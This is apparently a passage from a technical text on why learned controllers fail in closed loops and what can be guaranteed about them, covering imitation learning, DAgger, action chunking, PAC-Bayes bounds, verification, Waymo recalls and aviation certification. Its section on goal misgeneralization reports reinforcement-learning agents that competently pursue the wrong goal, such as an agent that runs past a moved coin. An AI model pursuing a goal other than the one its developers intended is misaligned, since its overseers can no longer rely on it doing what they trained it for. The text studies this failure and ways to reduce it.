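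Suppose the network's output stays flat at −0.7 for all x above 1, where it had no training data. If something pushes x to 3, the next states are 2.9, 2.78 and 2.64, and x takes nine steps to fall below 1, compared with two under the expert. If the push is to 4, the next states are 4.1, 4.22 and 4.36, and x keeps growing. The boundary between recovery and growth is 3.5, where the plant's growth of 0.2 × 3.5 cancels the network's −0.7. Each step multiplies x's distance from 3.5 by 1.2.

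The squared error is at most 0.0025 on every training example and on every test example from the same range, so the failure can't be predicted from either the training or the test loss. Another network could have the same outputs for x between −1 and 1, but with outputs that keep falling by 0.3 per unit of x beyond 1. With that network, the system would recover from any upward push, but no test on demonstrated states could distinguish the two networks.

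### How mistakes add up

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out how large a total penalty imitation errors can cause over a run of T steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result and improves on it. The result assumes that each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and that the policy's action differs from the expert's with average probability e in the states that the expert visits.

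Until its first mistake, the policy visits the same states as the expert. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most eₜ, the error rate at step t of the expert's runs. After that, the policy may be in states unlike any in its training data, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. At most T steps remain, so the expected extra cost is at most

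T(e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) = eT².

With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the total error can reach 10, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only the step on which it happened.

Growth of this order can occur. In an example that Ross and colleagues take from Kääriäinen, a model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous item and is wrong 1% of the time when the previous item is correct. If it predicts from its own previous predictions instead, it can make about 29 mistakes in 100 steps, because one mistake makes the following predictions wrong until another mistake reverses it.

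The cost can be much lower if the error rate is e in the states the policy itself visits. Let k be the most a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the policy controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. Giving the policy one more step adds at most k times the chance of a mistake at that step. Letting the policy control all T steps therefore adds at most keT to the expert's total cost.

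This is an improvement only if the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes. In the worked example, an action that is off by d moves x by d, and the expert then halves the deviation at each step, so the deviations add up to at most 2d. On a track without barriers, one wrong turn can end the run, so k can be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than before.

### Collecting the states that the policy visits

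Nobody knows which states a policy will visit until it runs. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed, therefore alternates between training and running:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy control the system, and record the states it visits.
3. Have the expert label each of these states with the action it would have taken.
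4. Add the new examples to the old ones, train again on all of them, and return to step 2.

The final policy is the one that does best in validation. The expert can also take over at random steps in the early rounds, so that a poor policy does not fill the data set with states a better one would never reach.

With enough data in each round, after about T rounds (ignoring logarithmic factors), at least one policy's loss on the states it visits is within order 1/T of the lowest loss any single policy could reach on all the collected data. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which holds for the linear controllers in the experiments but not for neural networks.

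In one experiment, a controller steered a kart around a floating track in the game Super Tux Kart, using a shrunken image of the screen. Training on more laps by a human expert did not improve behaviour cloning, because the laps were all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap per round, the kart no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. With DAgger, the training data included examples of being stuck, and the policy learned to get out.

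DAgger helped much less in handwriting recognition, where each prediction affects only a small part of the next input. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%.

DAgger adds only states that come up while it collects data. In the worked example, if every run starts between −1 and 1 and nothing disturbs it, the learned controller keeps the state in that range. DAgger then never records the expert's action at x = 4, and the flat part of the policy doesn't change. To avoid this, whoever sets up the training runs has to include the pushes.

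### Rewards that swing while the loss stays steady

Small changes in the weights can also have large effects in a closed loop. Suppose the expert in the worked example applied only u = −0.21x, which gives x′ = 0.99x. A copy that applied u = −0.19x would give x′ = 1.01x. For x between −1 and 1, their outputs differ by at most 0.02, but after 1,000 steps the expert would have shrunk a deviation to almost nothing, while the copy would have multiplied it by about 21,000.

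Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, found a similar sensitivity in simulated walking robots. They trained networks to imitate an expert over runs of 1,000 steps, using 900 demonstrations. For a two-legged walker, the reward could change by more than half of its maximum between consecutive weight updates, while the imitation loss varied by less than 1% of its range over the same updates.

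Block and colleagues attribute the swings to noise in SGD's gradients, which the closed loop amplifies, because larger batches and faster reductions in the step size reduced them. The swings also faded towards the end of training as the step size shrank to zero. They persisted when every training step used fresh demonstrations, so lack of data was not the cause. Changing the architecture or adding regularisation did not remove them either.

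The most effective remedy was to use a running average of the weights. After each update, the averaged weights w̃ become

w̃ → (1 − γ)w̃ + γw,

where w is SGD's current weight vector and γ is a small number. SGD with a fixed step size keeps jumping around a good solution, and averaging cancels much of this movement. Block and colleagues illustrate the effect with a reward that falls off a cliff once the weights are too far from the best ones. SGD keeps crossing the edge, while the average stays inside.

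For a fully connected network controlling the walker, averaging cut the range of rewards during the middle half of training from 0.19 to 0.03 of the expert's reward. For a transformer, it cut the range from 0.56 to 0.10. With only 200 demonstrations and a constant step size, averaging also raised the fully connected network's final reward from 0.60 to 0.85. Rewards swung much less for a four-legged robot and a humanoid, so the size of the swings depends on the system as well as the optimiser.

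Language models also receive their own outputs as inputs when they write text. In the same study, models from neighbouring training updates continued a children's story differently, although their losses were almost equal.

The checkpoint with the lowest imitation loss may therefore be a poor controller. A developer has to run checkpoints to compare them properly, and a single training run gives little assurance about the next update.

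### When errors must grow exponentially

The bound of eT² counts any difference from the expert's action as a mistake. That makes sense for choices such as pressing a button. If the action is a steering angle, a learned policy almost never matches the expert exactly, so e is close to 1, and the bound is vacuous and does not exclude exponential growth.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially even when the plant is stable, both by itself and under the expert's control. Stable here means that the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially. In the problems they study, the error on the expert's states becomes small with enough demonstrations. But for every algorithm that returns a smooth, deterministic policy, there is such a problem on which the error in use exceeds the error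 on the expert's states by a factor of order 1.05^H after H steps, up to a fixed ceiling. The value of 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

The proof uses two plants whose demonstrations look identical, so the data don't show which plant the policy is controlling. Each plant has a state of two numbers, and the demonstrations show how the expert responds to deviations in the second number but not in the first. A policy that copies the demonstrations must still respond to deviations in the first number with some strength a. For one setting of the construction, each step multiplies such a deviation by 1.5 + a in one plant and by a − 0.875 in the other. These factors differ by 2.375, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.1875 or more, and the deviation grows in that plant.

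Both plants are stable without control, so doing nothing would be safe. But one is stable only because its two numbers interact, and copying the expert cancels that interaction. In simulations of such a system, the learned policy's error in controlling the system rose during training while the validation loss fell, and random actions did better than any of the learned policies.

The result covers every method that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth policy that is either deterministic or adds the same kind of noise in every state. If the plant may be unstable, growth of order 2^H is unavoidable in the worst case for any policy at all. The proof of this second claim needs a state with at least 61 dimensions for a run of 1,000 steps, so it does not apply to the worked example, whose state is a single number.

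Errors need not grow exponentially if the demonstrations cover enough states. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the error of behaviour cloning stays limited in use when the expert stabilises the plant, the policies are smooth and the expert's states are spread widely and evenly enough. In the worked example, the copy would recover from a push to 4 if the demonstrations covered states from −5 to 5 and the copy stayed within 0.05 of the expert over that whole range.

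### Several actions at a time

Most current robot policies use action chunking, which means they predict a short sequence of actions from one observation and carry out all or part of it before looking again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proved that chunking can prevent errors from growing exponentially if the plant is stable by itself. While the policy is not reacting to the state, the plant's own stability shrinks earlier deviations. If the chunks are long enough, the error in use is at most a constant times the error on demonstrations, however long the run.

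Robot arms often meet this condition, because a fast low-level controller keeps the arm close to the position the policy outputs. The plant in the worked example does not meet it, and an unnoticed deviation there would grow about sixfold during a chunk of ten actions.

For unstable plants, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions in some of the demonstrations, while recording the actions the expert intended. The data then include the expert's recoveries from small deviations. In their theory, one round of data collection is enough, whereas DAgger queries the expert repeatedly. Larger noise covers larger deviations. In the worked example, noise of up to 1 would spread the recorded states between −2 and 2, so the data would still not include a recovery from a push to 4.

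Experiments suggest that stability is only part of why chunking works. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares chunking with policies that choose a new action at every step but use an observation from several steps earlier. The table shows success rates (%) on simulated robot tasks. In the last column, a chunking policy chooses each action from an observation with a random delay.

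| Tasks | One action, current observation | Action chunking | One action, fixed delay | One action, random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic, hanging up a tool | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so making fewer decisions cannot explain the gains on the Libero tasks. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that older observations help because the system had less time to drift from the demonstrated states before they were recorded. Older observations also help with pauses. For example, a person opening a drawer often waits briefly after gripping the handle, and a policy that sees only the current image cannot tell how long the wait has lasted.

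On the tool task, a fixed delay did much worse than chunking, but a random delay did almost as well. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunking policy also works like an ensemble, because it learns to predict the same action from observations made at many different times before it.

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested the stability explanation more directly by adding a small error to an action and measuring whether its effect grew or shrank. Neither finishing the chunk nor planning again consistently shrank the effect. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), noisy demonstrations raised success rates in some settings but did not clearly reduce the need for long chunks. The theory requires the expert to act on the current state alone, which this one did not do, so the experiment was not a clean test.

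### New levels in games

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect reward, so the policy sees the states its own actions lead to. This removes one cause of failure, but the policy can still fail when the environment changes. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) reports that networks trained on a single level of a video game usually fail on new levels. Training on levels generated by a program helped in some games, but success on levels designed by people depended heavily on the design of the generator.

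Cobbe and colleagues built Procgen, a set of games with generated levels, to measure this. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), they recommend training on 500 levels of each game and testing on others, because agents begin to generalise at around that number. Agents trained on 500 levels for 200 million steps still overfitted a lot in most games. In some of the others, the gap between training and test scores was small only because both scores were poor.

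Like video frames from the same drive, steps from the same level are not independent observations. A policy trained on 200 million steps from 500 levels therefore has only 500 examples of how levels differ.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A policy can also keep its skills in a new environment but use them for the wrong purpose. Langosco and colleagues studied this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using slightly modified Procgen games. In one game, the agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles.

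During training, the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward, so no amount of training on those levels could separate them. Similarly, x and |x| can't be told apart using only positive inputs. Langosco and colleagues found that more varied training levels can reduce the failure, because the two goals then sometimes conflict.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes this from ordinary incompetence in new conditions because the remedies differ. Suppose a policy plans with one model of how the world responds to its actions and another of which outcomes are good. A better model of the world makes its plans more effective, but if its model of good outcomes is wrong, the policy gets better at reaching the wrong outcomes.

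Rare levels that separate the goals have little influence on the average, just as rare groups of inputs do. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that minimises the largest shortfall from the best possible reward on any level. It proves that the wrong goal can remain when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest shortfall.

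In experiments with simple grid worlds, methods based on this idea were more robust than training on random levels, but they did not always find a policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall. They also require the set of possible levels to include some in which the goals conflict.

### Robot policies in slightly changed scenes

Many recent robot policies start from a large model pretrained on images and text, then learn from demonstrations to produce actions. LIBERO is a standard set of simulated tasks for testing them, such as opening a drawer or putting an object in its place. The best policies now succeed in more than 98% of attempts under the original conditions. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) makes seven kinds of change to these tasks, including moving the camera, starting the robot in a different pose and rewording the instruction.

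The table shows success rates (%) after each kind of change. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT are two of the models in the original study. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) introduces MCF-Proto, which describes movements relative to a frame it infers from the robot's observations, instead of one fixed to the room. *ΔWAM* (2026) introduces a policy that uses a model of how actions change the scene.

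| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | MCF-Proto | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.8 | 56.4 | 69.7 | not given |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5 | 31.9 | 66.0 | 96.2 |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 91.2 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 88.7 | 98.3 | not given |
| Background | 34.8 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 94.1 |
| Sensor noise | 15.2 | 75.8 | 84.0 | not given |
| Layout of objects | 28.5 | 74.2 | 82.1 | not given |
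| All changes | 15.6 | 69.6 | not given | 87.8 |

The overall success rate has risen quickly, from 15.6% for OpenVLA to 87.8% for ΔWAM. The next-best policy in that comparison, π0.5, scored 2.1 points lower than ΔWAM. Changing the robot's starting pose was the hardest change for OpenVLA-OFT, but it is among the easier ones for the newest policy.

ΔWAM still fails in 12.2% of attempts in the changed scenes, almost seven times the 1.8% in the original ones. Over a long task, a small drop in reliability at each step is enough to cause this. If a task lasts 300 steps and the first unrecoverable mistake ends it, these failure rates imply that the chance of such a mistake at each step is about 0.006% in the original scenes and 0.043% in the changed ones.

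Changes in geometry remain the hardest to handle. *ΔWAM* reports that its method does not by itself solve changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of objects. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a different design, where a separate planner turns the instruction into simpler steps and passes them to the part that produces movements. Rewording the instruction therefore causes little trouble, but the part that produces movements still has a limited ability to adapt them when objects are in places it did not see in training.

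## What can be guaranteed for a learned controller

In a closed loop, the steps of a run are not independent draws from a fixed distribution. The bounds for classifiers therefore do not apply to single steps, but they can apply to whole runs.

### Each environment as one example

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, treat an environment as one example and a whole run in it as one prediction. The environment is everything outside the robot that affects the run, such as the obstacles in a room, gusts of wind or the object to be gripped. The method has five steps:

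1. Draw N training environments independently from some distribution.
2. Choose a prior distribution over policies without looking at them.
3. Simulate policies in every training environment and give each run a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.
4. Choose a posterior distribution over policies that makes the average cost plus the PAC-Bayes penalty as small as possible.
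5. Compute the PAC-Bayes bound given earlier, with the average cost as the training loss and N as the number of examples.

The bound assumes only that the environments are independent, so the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way. Small errors that compound raise the cost of the run, so the bound includes them. The robot's dynamics and sensors can be as complicated as the simulator allows. As with game levels, though, the sample size is the number of environments, not the number of steps.

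In the first experiment, a simulated vehicle drove for five seconds at 2.5 metres per second among 20 to 40 cylinders. It measured the distance to obstacles in 20 directions and steered away from nearby ones. Majumdar and colleagues chose a distribution over 50 steering rules that differed in how strongly they made the vehicle react. The table shows the upper bound on the collision rate, guaranteed with 99% confidence, and the collision rate in 100,000 new environments.

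| Training environments | Guaranteed to be at most (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 13.5 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 12.1 | 8.8 |
| 10,000 | 9.6 | 8.3 |

Using more environments improved the guarantee but hardly changed how well the controller drove. The bounds are tight because there were only 50 rules to choose from. With a uniform prior, the divergence between prior and posterior therefore cannot exceed ln 50, or 3.9 nats, whereas it was thousands of nats for Dziugaite and Roy's digit classifiers. If a held-out test in 10,000 new environments had found the same collision rate, it would have given a slightly tighter bound of about 9.0%.

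When the vehicle could use any setting of ten steering weights instead of 50 fixed rules, it drove better but had a weaker guarantee. With 100 training environments, the measured collision rate was 7.5% and the guaranteed upper bound was 22.4%.

In the second experiment, a neural network used a depth image of an object to choose where and at what angle a simulated robot arm would grip it. With 2,000 training objects, the guaranteed success rate was 70.6%, again at 99% confidence, and the arm succeeded on 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. That test alone would support a guarantee of about 79%. The same network trained without the PAC-Bayes penalty succeeded on about 78% of new objects, so the penalty may also have improved the policy a little.

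Majumdar and colleagues also tried the steering rules on a small drone. After training in 1,000 simulated environments, the guaranteed success rate was 88.6%, but only for the simulator. The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights, which shows only that its real success rate is above about 72%, at 95% confidence.

### A limited change of environment

The guarantee can be extended to new distributions of environments that are close to the old one. Suppose the divergence of the new distribution D′ from the old distribution D is at most B. Whether a policy fails depends only on the environment, so its failure rates, c under D and c′ under D′, cannot differ by more than the distributions do: kl(c′, c) ≤ B, where kl is the measure of distance between error rates used in the PAC-Bayes proof. The largest c′ that satisfies this inequality is the new guarantee.

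Majumdar and colleagues tested this with obstacles that were somewhat larger in use than in training, which gave B = 0.082. With 10,000 training environments, the collision rate was guaranteed to be at most 18.5% and was measured at 8.0%. More data of the same kind would not help much, because a policy known to fail in exactly 5.6% of environments with the smaller obstacles, about the rate that ordinary training achieved, could still fail in up to 17% of those with the larger ones. Training in just 500 environments with the larger obstacles gave a bound of 17.0%, which is tighter than the 18.5% from 10,000 environments with the smaller ones.

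The researchers could calculate B because they had designed both distributions, but in a real application nobody can calculate the divergence between, for example, last year's streets and next year's.

### Stability built into the controller

A controller's average cost is weak evidence of whether the system can run out of control. Engineers call a system stable if the effects of disturbances die out when the disturbances do. More exactly, any sequence of disturbances with a finite total size must produce states and actions with a finite total size.

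*PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Ghoddousi Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues, 2025) uses a design that keeps the controlled system stable for every setting of the network's weights. The design needs a correct model of the plant, and the plant must already be stable, either on its own or with the help of a simple fixed controller.

The plant from the previous section, x′ = 1.2x + u, is unstable. Adding the fixed controller −0.7x turns it into

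x′ = 0.5x + v + w,

where v is an extra command from the network and w is a disturbance. At each step, the controller predicts the next state as 0.5x + v and subtracts this prediction from the state it then observes. If the model is right, the difference is exactly w. The network receives only these differences and uses them to choose v.

This removes the feedback that makes learned controllers hard to analyse, because the network's actions no longer affect its inputs. If the network's outputs die out whenever its inputs do, v dies out along with the disturbances, and so does x. Some network architectures have this property for all weights, so SGD can adjust the weights freely without producing an unstable controller.

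An incorrect model restores the feedback from the network's actions to its inputs. Suppose the plant actually follows 0.6x + v + w. The difference is then w plus 0.1 times the previous state, which depends on the network's earlier actions. A network that multiplied its input by 5 would make the state grow by about 7% per step, which no multiplier could do with a correct model.

Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues add a PAC-Bayes bound on the cost, in which a recorded sequence of disturbances takes the place of an environment. Unlike the bound that Majumdar and colleagues use, it applies to a single controller θ drawn once from the posterior Q. With S recorded sequences, a prior P and costs between 0 and C, the expected cost is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

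average cost on the S sequences + (1/λ)[ln(Q(θ)/P(θ)) + ln(1/δ)] + λC²/(8S).

The constant λ has to be fixed in advance. Suppose S = 1,000, C = 1 and δ = 5%, and the chosen controller is e¹⁰ times as probable under Q as under P. With λ = 320, the bound is about 8 percentage points above the average cost.

The stability guarantee holds for every setting of the weights and every disturbance sequence of finite total size, including sequences unlike any in the data, but it requires a correct plant model. The cost bound applies to the average cost over disturbances. It can fail with probability δ, and it no longer holds if the distribution of disturbances changes.

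Neither guarantee rules out accidents. A stable car can swing far out of its lane before it settles. The theory also excludes noise that never dies out, such as a fresh Gaussian disturbance at every step, although Ghoddousi Boroujeni and colleagues argue that disturbances of finite size are a good approximation in many applications. The cost must also be bounded, so they propose replacing an unbounded cost c with C·tanh(c/γ), where γ is a typical cost. A run that costs 3γ then counts almost exactly as much as one that costs 300γ, so the average barely reflects how bad the worst runs are.

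### Proving a property for every input

Verification proves that a network has a given property for every input in a region. It involves no sampling, so the result has no confidence level and does not depend on how often each input occurs.

A controller with two ReLU units shows how such a proof works. For x ≥ 0, let

u = −0.7[ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)].

This equals −0.7x up to x = 1 and stays at −0.7 beyond, like the failing controller in the previous section. Suppose we want to prove that u is never below −0.7 for x between 0 and 3. The simplest method tracks the range of each unit. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 3 and the second's between 0 and 2, so u lies between −2.1 and 1.4. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the method ignores that both units depend on the same x.

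Splitting the region at x = 1 solves the problem. For x below 1, the second unit is off and u = −0.7x. For x above 1, both units are on and u = −0.7. The network is linear in each part, so its extreme values are at the ends of the parts, and the lowest is −0.7.

A network with n hidden units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off units. Verifiers avoid checking most of them because a loose range is often enough to settle a whole group at once. The problem is still NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

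The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advice originally came from a table of about two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in far less memory. Each network has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, the angle between the two headings, and both speeds. It scores five options: clear of conflict, weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn, and strong right turn.

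In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a verifier called Reluplex and applied it to these networks. They proved that 42 of the networks never answer "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. Reluplex also found an input that violated another property, so developers can examine and repair that error. Some other checks did not finish in the time allowed.

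Later verifiers are much faster. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024, can prove properties of some image classifiers with millions of weights. But these properties are usually narrow, typically that the classifier's answer stays the same if every pixel of one given photograph changes by a small amount. A useful property for a driving network would be that it recognises every closed lane, but nobody knows how to define the set of all images of closed lanes as a condition on pixel values. ACAS Xu avoids this difficulty because its inputs are five physical quantities.

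A proof also covers only the mathematical object that the verifier analyses. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that rounding errors in computer arithmetic can make a "verified" network violate the property that was proved.

### Certificates for the closed loop

The proofs for ACAS Xu concern individual network outputs. Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on a series of outputs and on how both aircraft respond to them, so proving that they do requires a model of the plant, which here is the two aircraft.

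One way to do it is to find a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that falls at every step. For the two-unit controller, with mirror-image behaviour for negative x, and the plant x′ = 1.2x + u, one candidate is V(x) = |x|. For x from 0 to 1, the next state is 0.5x, so V halves. For larger x, the next state is 1.2x − 0.7, so V falls as long as x is below 3.5, the boundary found earlier. By symmetry, V falls everywhere between −3.5 and 3.5 except at zero, so every run that starts in this range converges to zero.

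A barrier certificate proves the weaker property that the state never leaves a safe region. From any x between −3 and 3, the next state lies between −2.9 and 2.9. The state therefore stays between −3 and 3 forever, even if a disturbance of up to 0.1 is added at each step.

Both proofs depend on the plant model. If the plant actually grows by 25% per step instead of 20%, a state of 3 moves to 3.05 and keeps growing. The system then fails even though the network is unchanged and every verified statement about its outputs is still true.

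Simple functions such as |x| rarely work as Lyapunov functions for complicated plants. In 2019, Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao therefore proposed training a second network as the Lyapunov function. A verifier searches for states in which the function does not fall, and training continues on those states until the verifier finds none. The final check is a proof, so it does not matter that the function came from training. This works for systems with few state variables, such as a pendulum. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. For example, dividing each of 3 variables into 10 ranges gives a thousand boxes to check, while 12 variables give a trillion.

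A supervisor can also enforce a certificate while the system runs. It predicts the next state for each action that the network proposes, and replaces the action with one from a simple backup controller if the predicted state is too close to the edge of the safe region. The proof then has to cover only the supervisor, the backup and the plant model, and the network can be any size. But the supervisor needs an accurate estimate of the current state. If a car's sensors miss a line of cones, the supervisor will not intervene when the network steers towards them.

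### Evidence from failure-free trials

When nobody can model a system well enough, the remaining evidence is how it performs in use. If the system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in N trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. This is below 5% when p is above about (ln 20)/N, or 3/N, so N trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/N at 95% confidence. With one failure the limit is about 4.7/N, and with three it is about 7.8/N.

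The rule does not require a model of the system or its surroundings. Like any held-out test, it does require that the trials are independent and drawn from the same distribution the system will meet in use, and that the system does not change.

The amount of testing needed becomes very large when failures are rare. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than American drivers. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by this rate is 275 million miles.

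### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (about 182 instead of 1,023), and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death (about 3 instead of 58). It does not report deaths separately because it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison.

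With three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, the true rate is below about 0.03 per million miles at 95% confidence. The human rate is 0.21, so chance cannot explain the difference. The evidence for individual cities is weaker. Three of the five had no serious crashes, which the company reports as a 100% reduction in each. The table applies the 3/N rule to these three, with rates per million miles.

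| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Human rate | Highest rate consistent with no crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

In Los Angeles, the cars have almost certainly had a lower rate than human drivers. In Atlanta, the data do not exclude a higher rate. Austin is borderline. For the limits to hold for all five cities at once, ln 100 must replace ln 20, which raises Austin's limit to 0.22, above the human rate.

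Independent researchers have reached similar conclusions from older data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, presents the institute's study *Rise of the machines*, which covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. By this measure, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Total crashes ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often. The researchers limit their conclusions to the vehicles and conditions they examined.

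### Closed freeway lanes

These Waymo comparisons exclude freeways, where the company says it has driven too few miles. Its cars did well on average on city streets but repeatedly made the same dangerous mistake on freeways.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo told the US road safety regulator that one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix on April 11, and that five did so on April 19. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed the incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

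Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, began updating their software on June 16 and started returning them to freeways on June 25. The update was meant to make the vehicles recognise construction zones better, give those zones more priority and slow down near them.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that California barred the company's driverless cars from state freeways on November 11. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the failures had recurred after earlier corrections.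 Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

The crash statistics could not have revealed this problem, even if they had included freeways. Driving into a closed lane is not a crash, and closures are a small part of all driving, so they barely affect an average over hundreds of millions of miles. The sample size for this problem is the number of closures the cars have met. If a fleet drives a million freeway miles and meets 100 closures without a mistake, that shows only that it fails at fewer than about 3% of closures.

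These trials are not independent either. All the cars run much the same software, so if one misreads a closure, others that reach it are likely to do the same. The 13 incidents in the recall report happened on only three days, so statistically they are closer to three failures than to 13. Likewise, a hundred cars correctly passing the same closure is much weaker evidence than cars correctly passing a hundred different closures.

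Software updates cause a further problem. Waymo combines the miles from all versions of its software because splitting them by version would make the comparisons less precise. That is reasonable for measuring its overall effect on safety, but the count of failure-free closures has to restart from zero after a change to how the cars handle construction zones.

In an earlier recall, in December 2025, Waymo updated about 3,000 vehicles because its cars had driven past stopped school buses multiple times. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the regulator is now investigating whether that update failed, because most of the violations happened after it.

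On November 19 the company filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488. Waymo had completed the update for intersections by November 6 but, according to The Straits Times, was still working on the one for closed lanes.

California will lift its ban when Waymo shows that its corrections work. The conditions reported by CBS News require evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, but don't set a maximum failure rate. If the state wanted 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures, the cars would have to encounter about 3,000 different closures without entering any. Waymo can run these tests faster in simulation or with a safety driver on board, but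 simulated closures are useful evidence only to the extent that they resemble real ones.

### Certification in aviation

Aviation regulators set some requirements that are too strict for trials to verify. For large passenger aircraft, a failure that would cause a crash with many deaths should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. By the 3/N rule, verifying this would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft. Regulators therefore also examine how the manufacturer designed the system and whether other parts of the aircraft would contain a failure.

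For ordinary software, developers trace each part of the program to a written requirement and test it against that requirement. The individual weights of a neural network do not correspond to requirements in this way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed learning assurance, which applies similar discipline to the data and the training process. Under its guidance, first published in 2021 and extended in 2024, developers should define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the data cover those conditions, and keep the test data separate from the training data. They should also provide quantified generalisation bounds and evidence that small input changes do not cause large output changes. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more detailed rules.

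A generalisation bound cannot by itself guarantee an error rate of one in a billion. Even a network that makes no errors on a million independent test cases is guaranteed only to have an error rate below about 3 in a million per case. Such a network could still be acceptable in a larger system if an independent monitor catches most of its errors, but the developer then has to show that the monitor does not fail on the same inputs as the network.

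The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for this kind of development process. It was still a draft in early 2025. Like EASA's guidance, it concerns networks whose weights stay fixed after approval. A developer who retrains such a network has to renew the evidence that depends on its weights.
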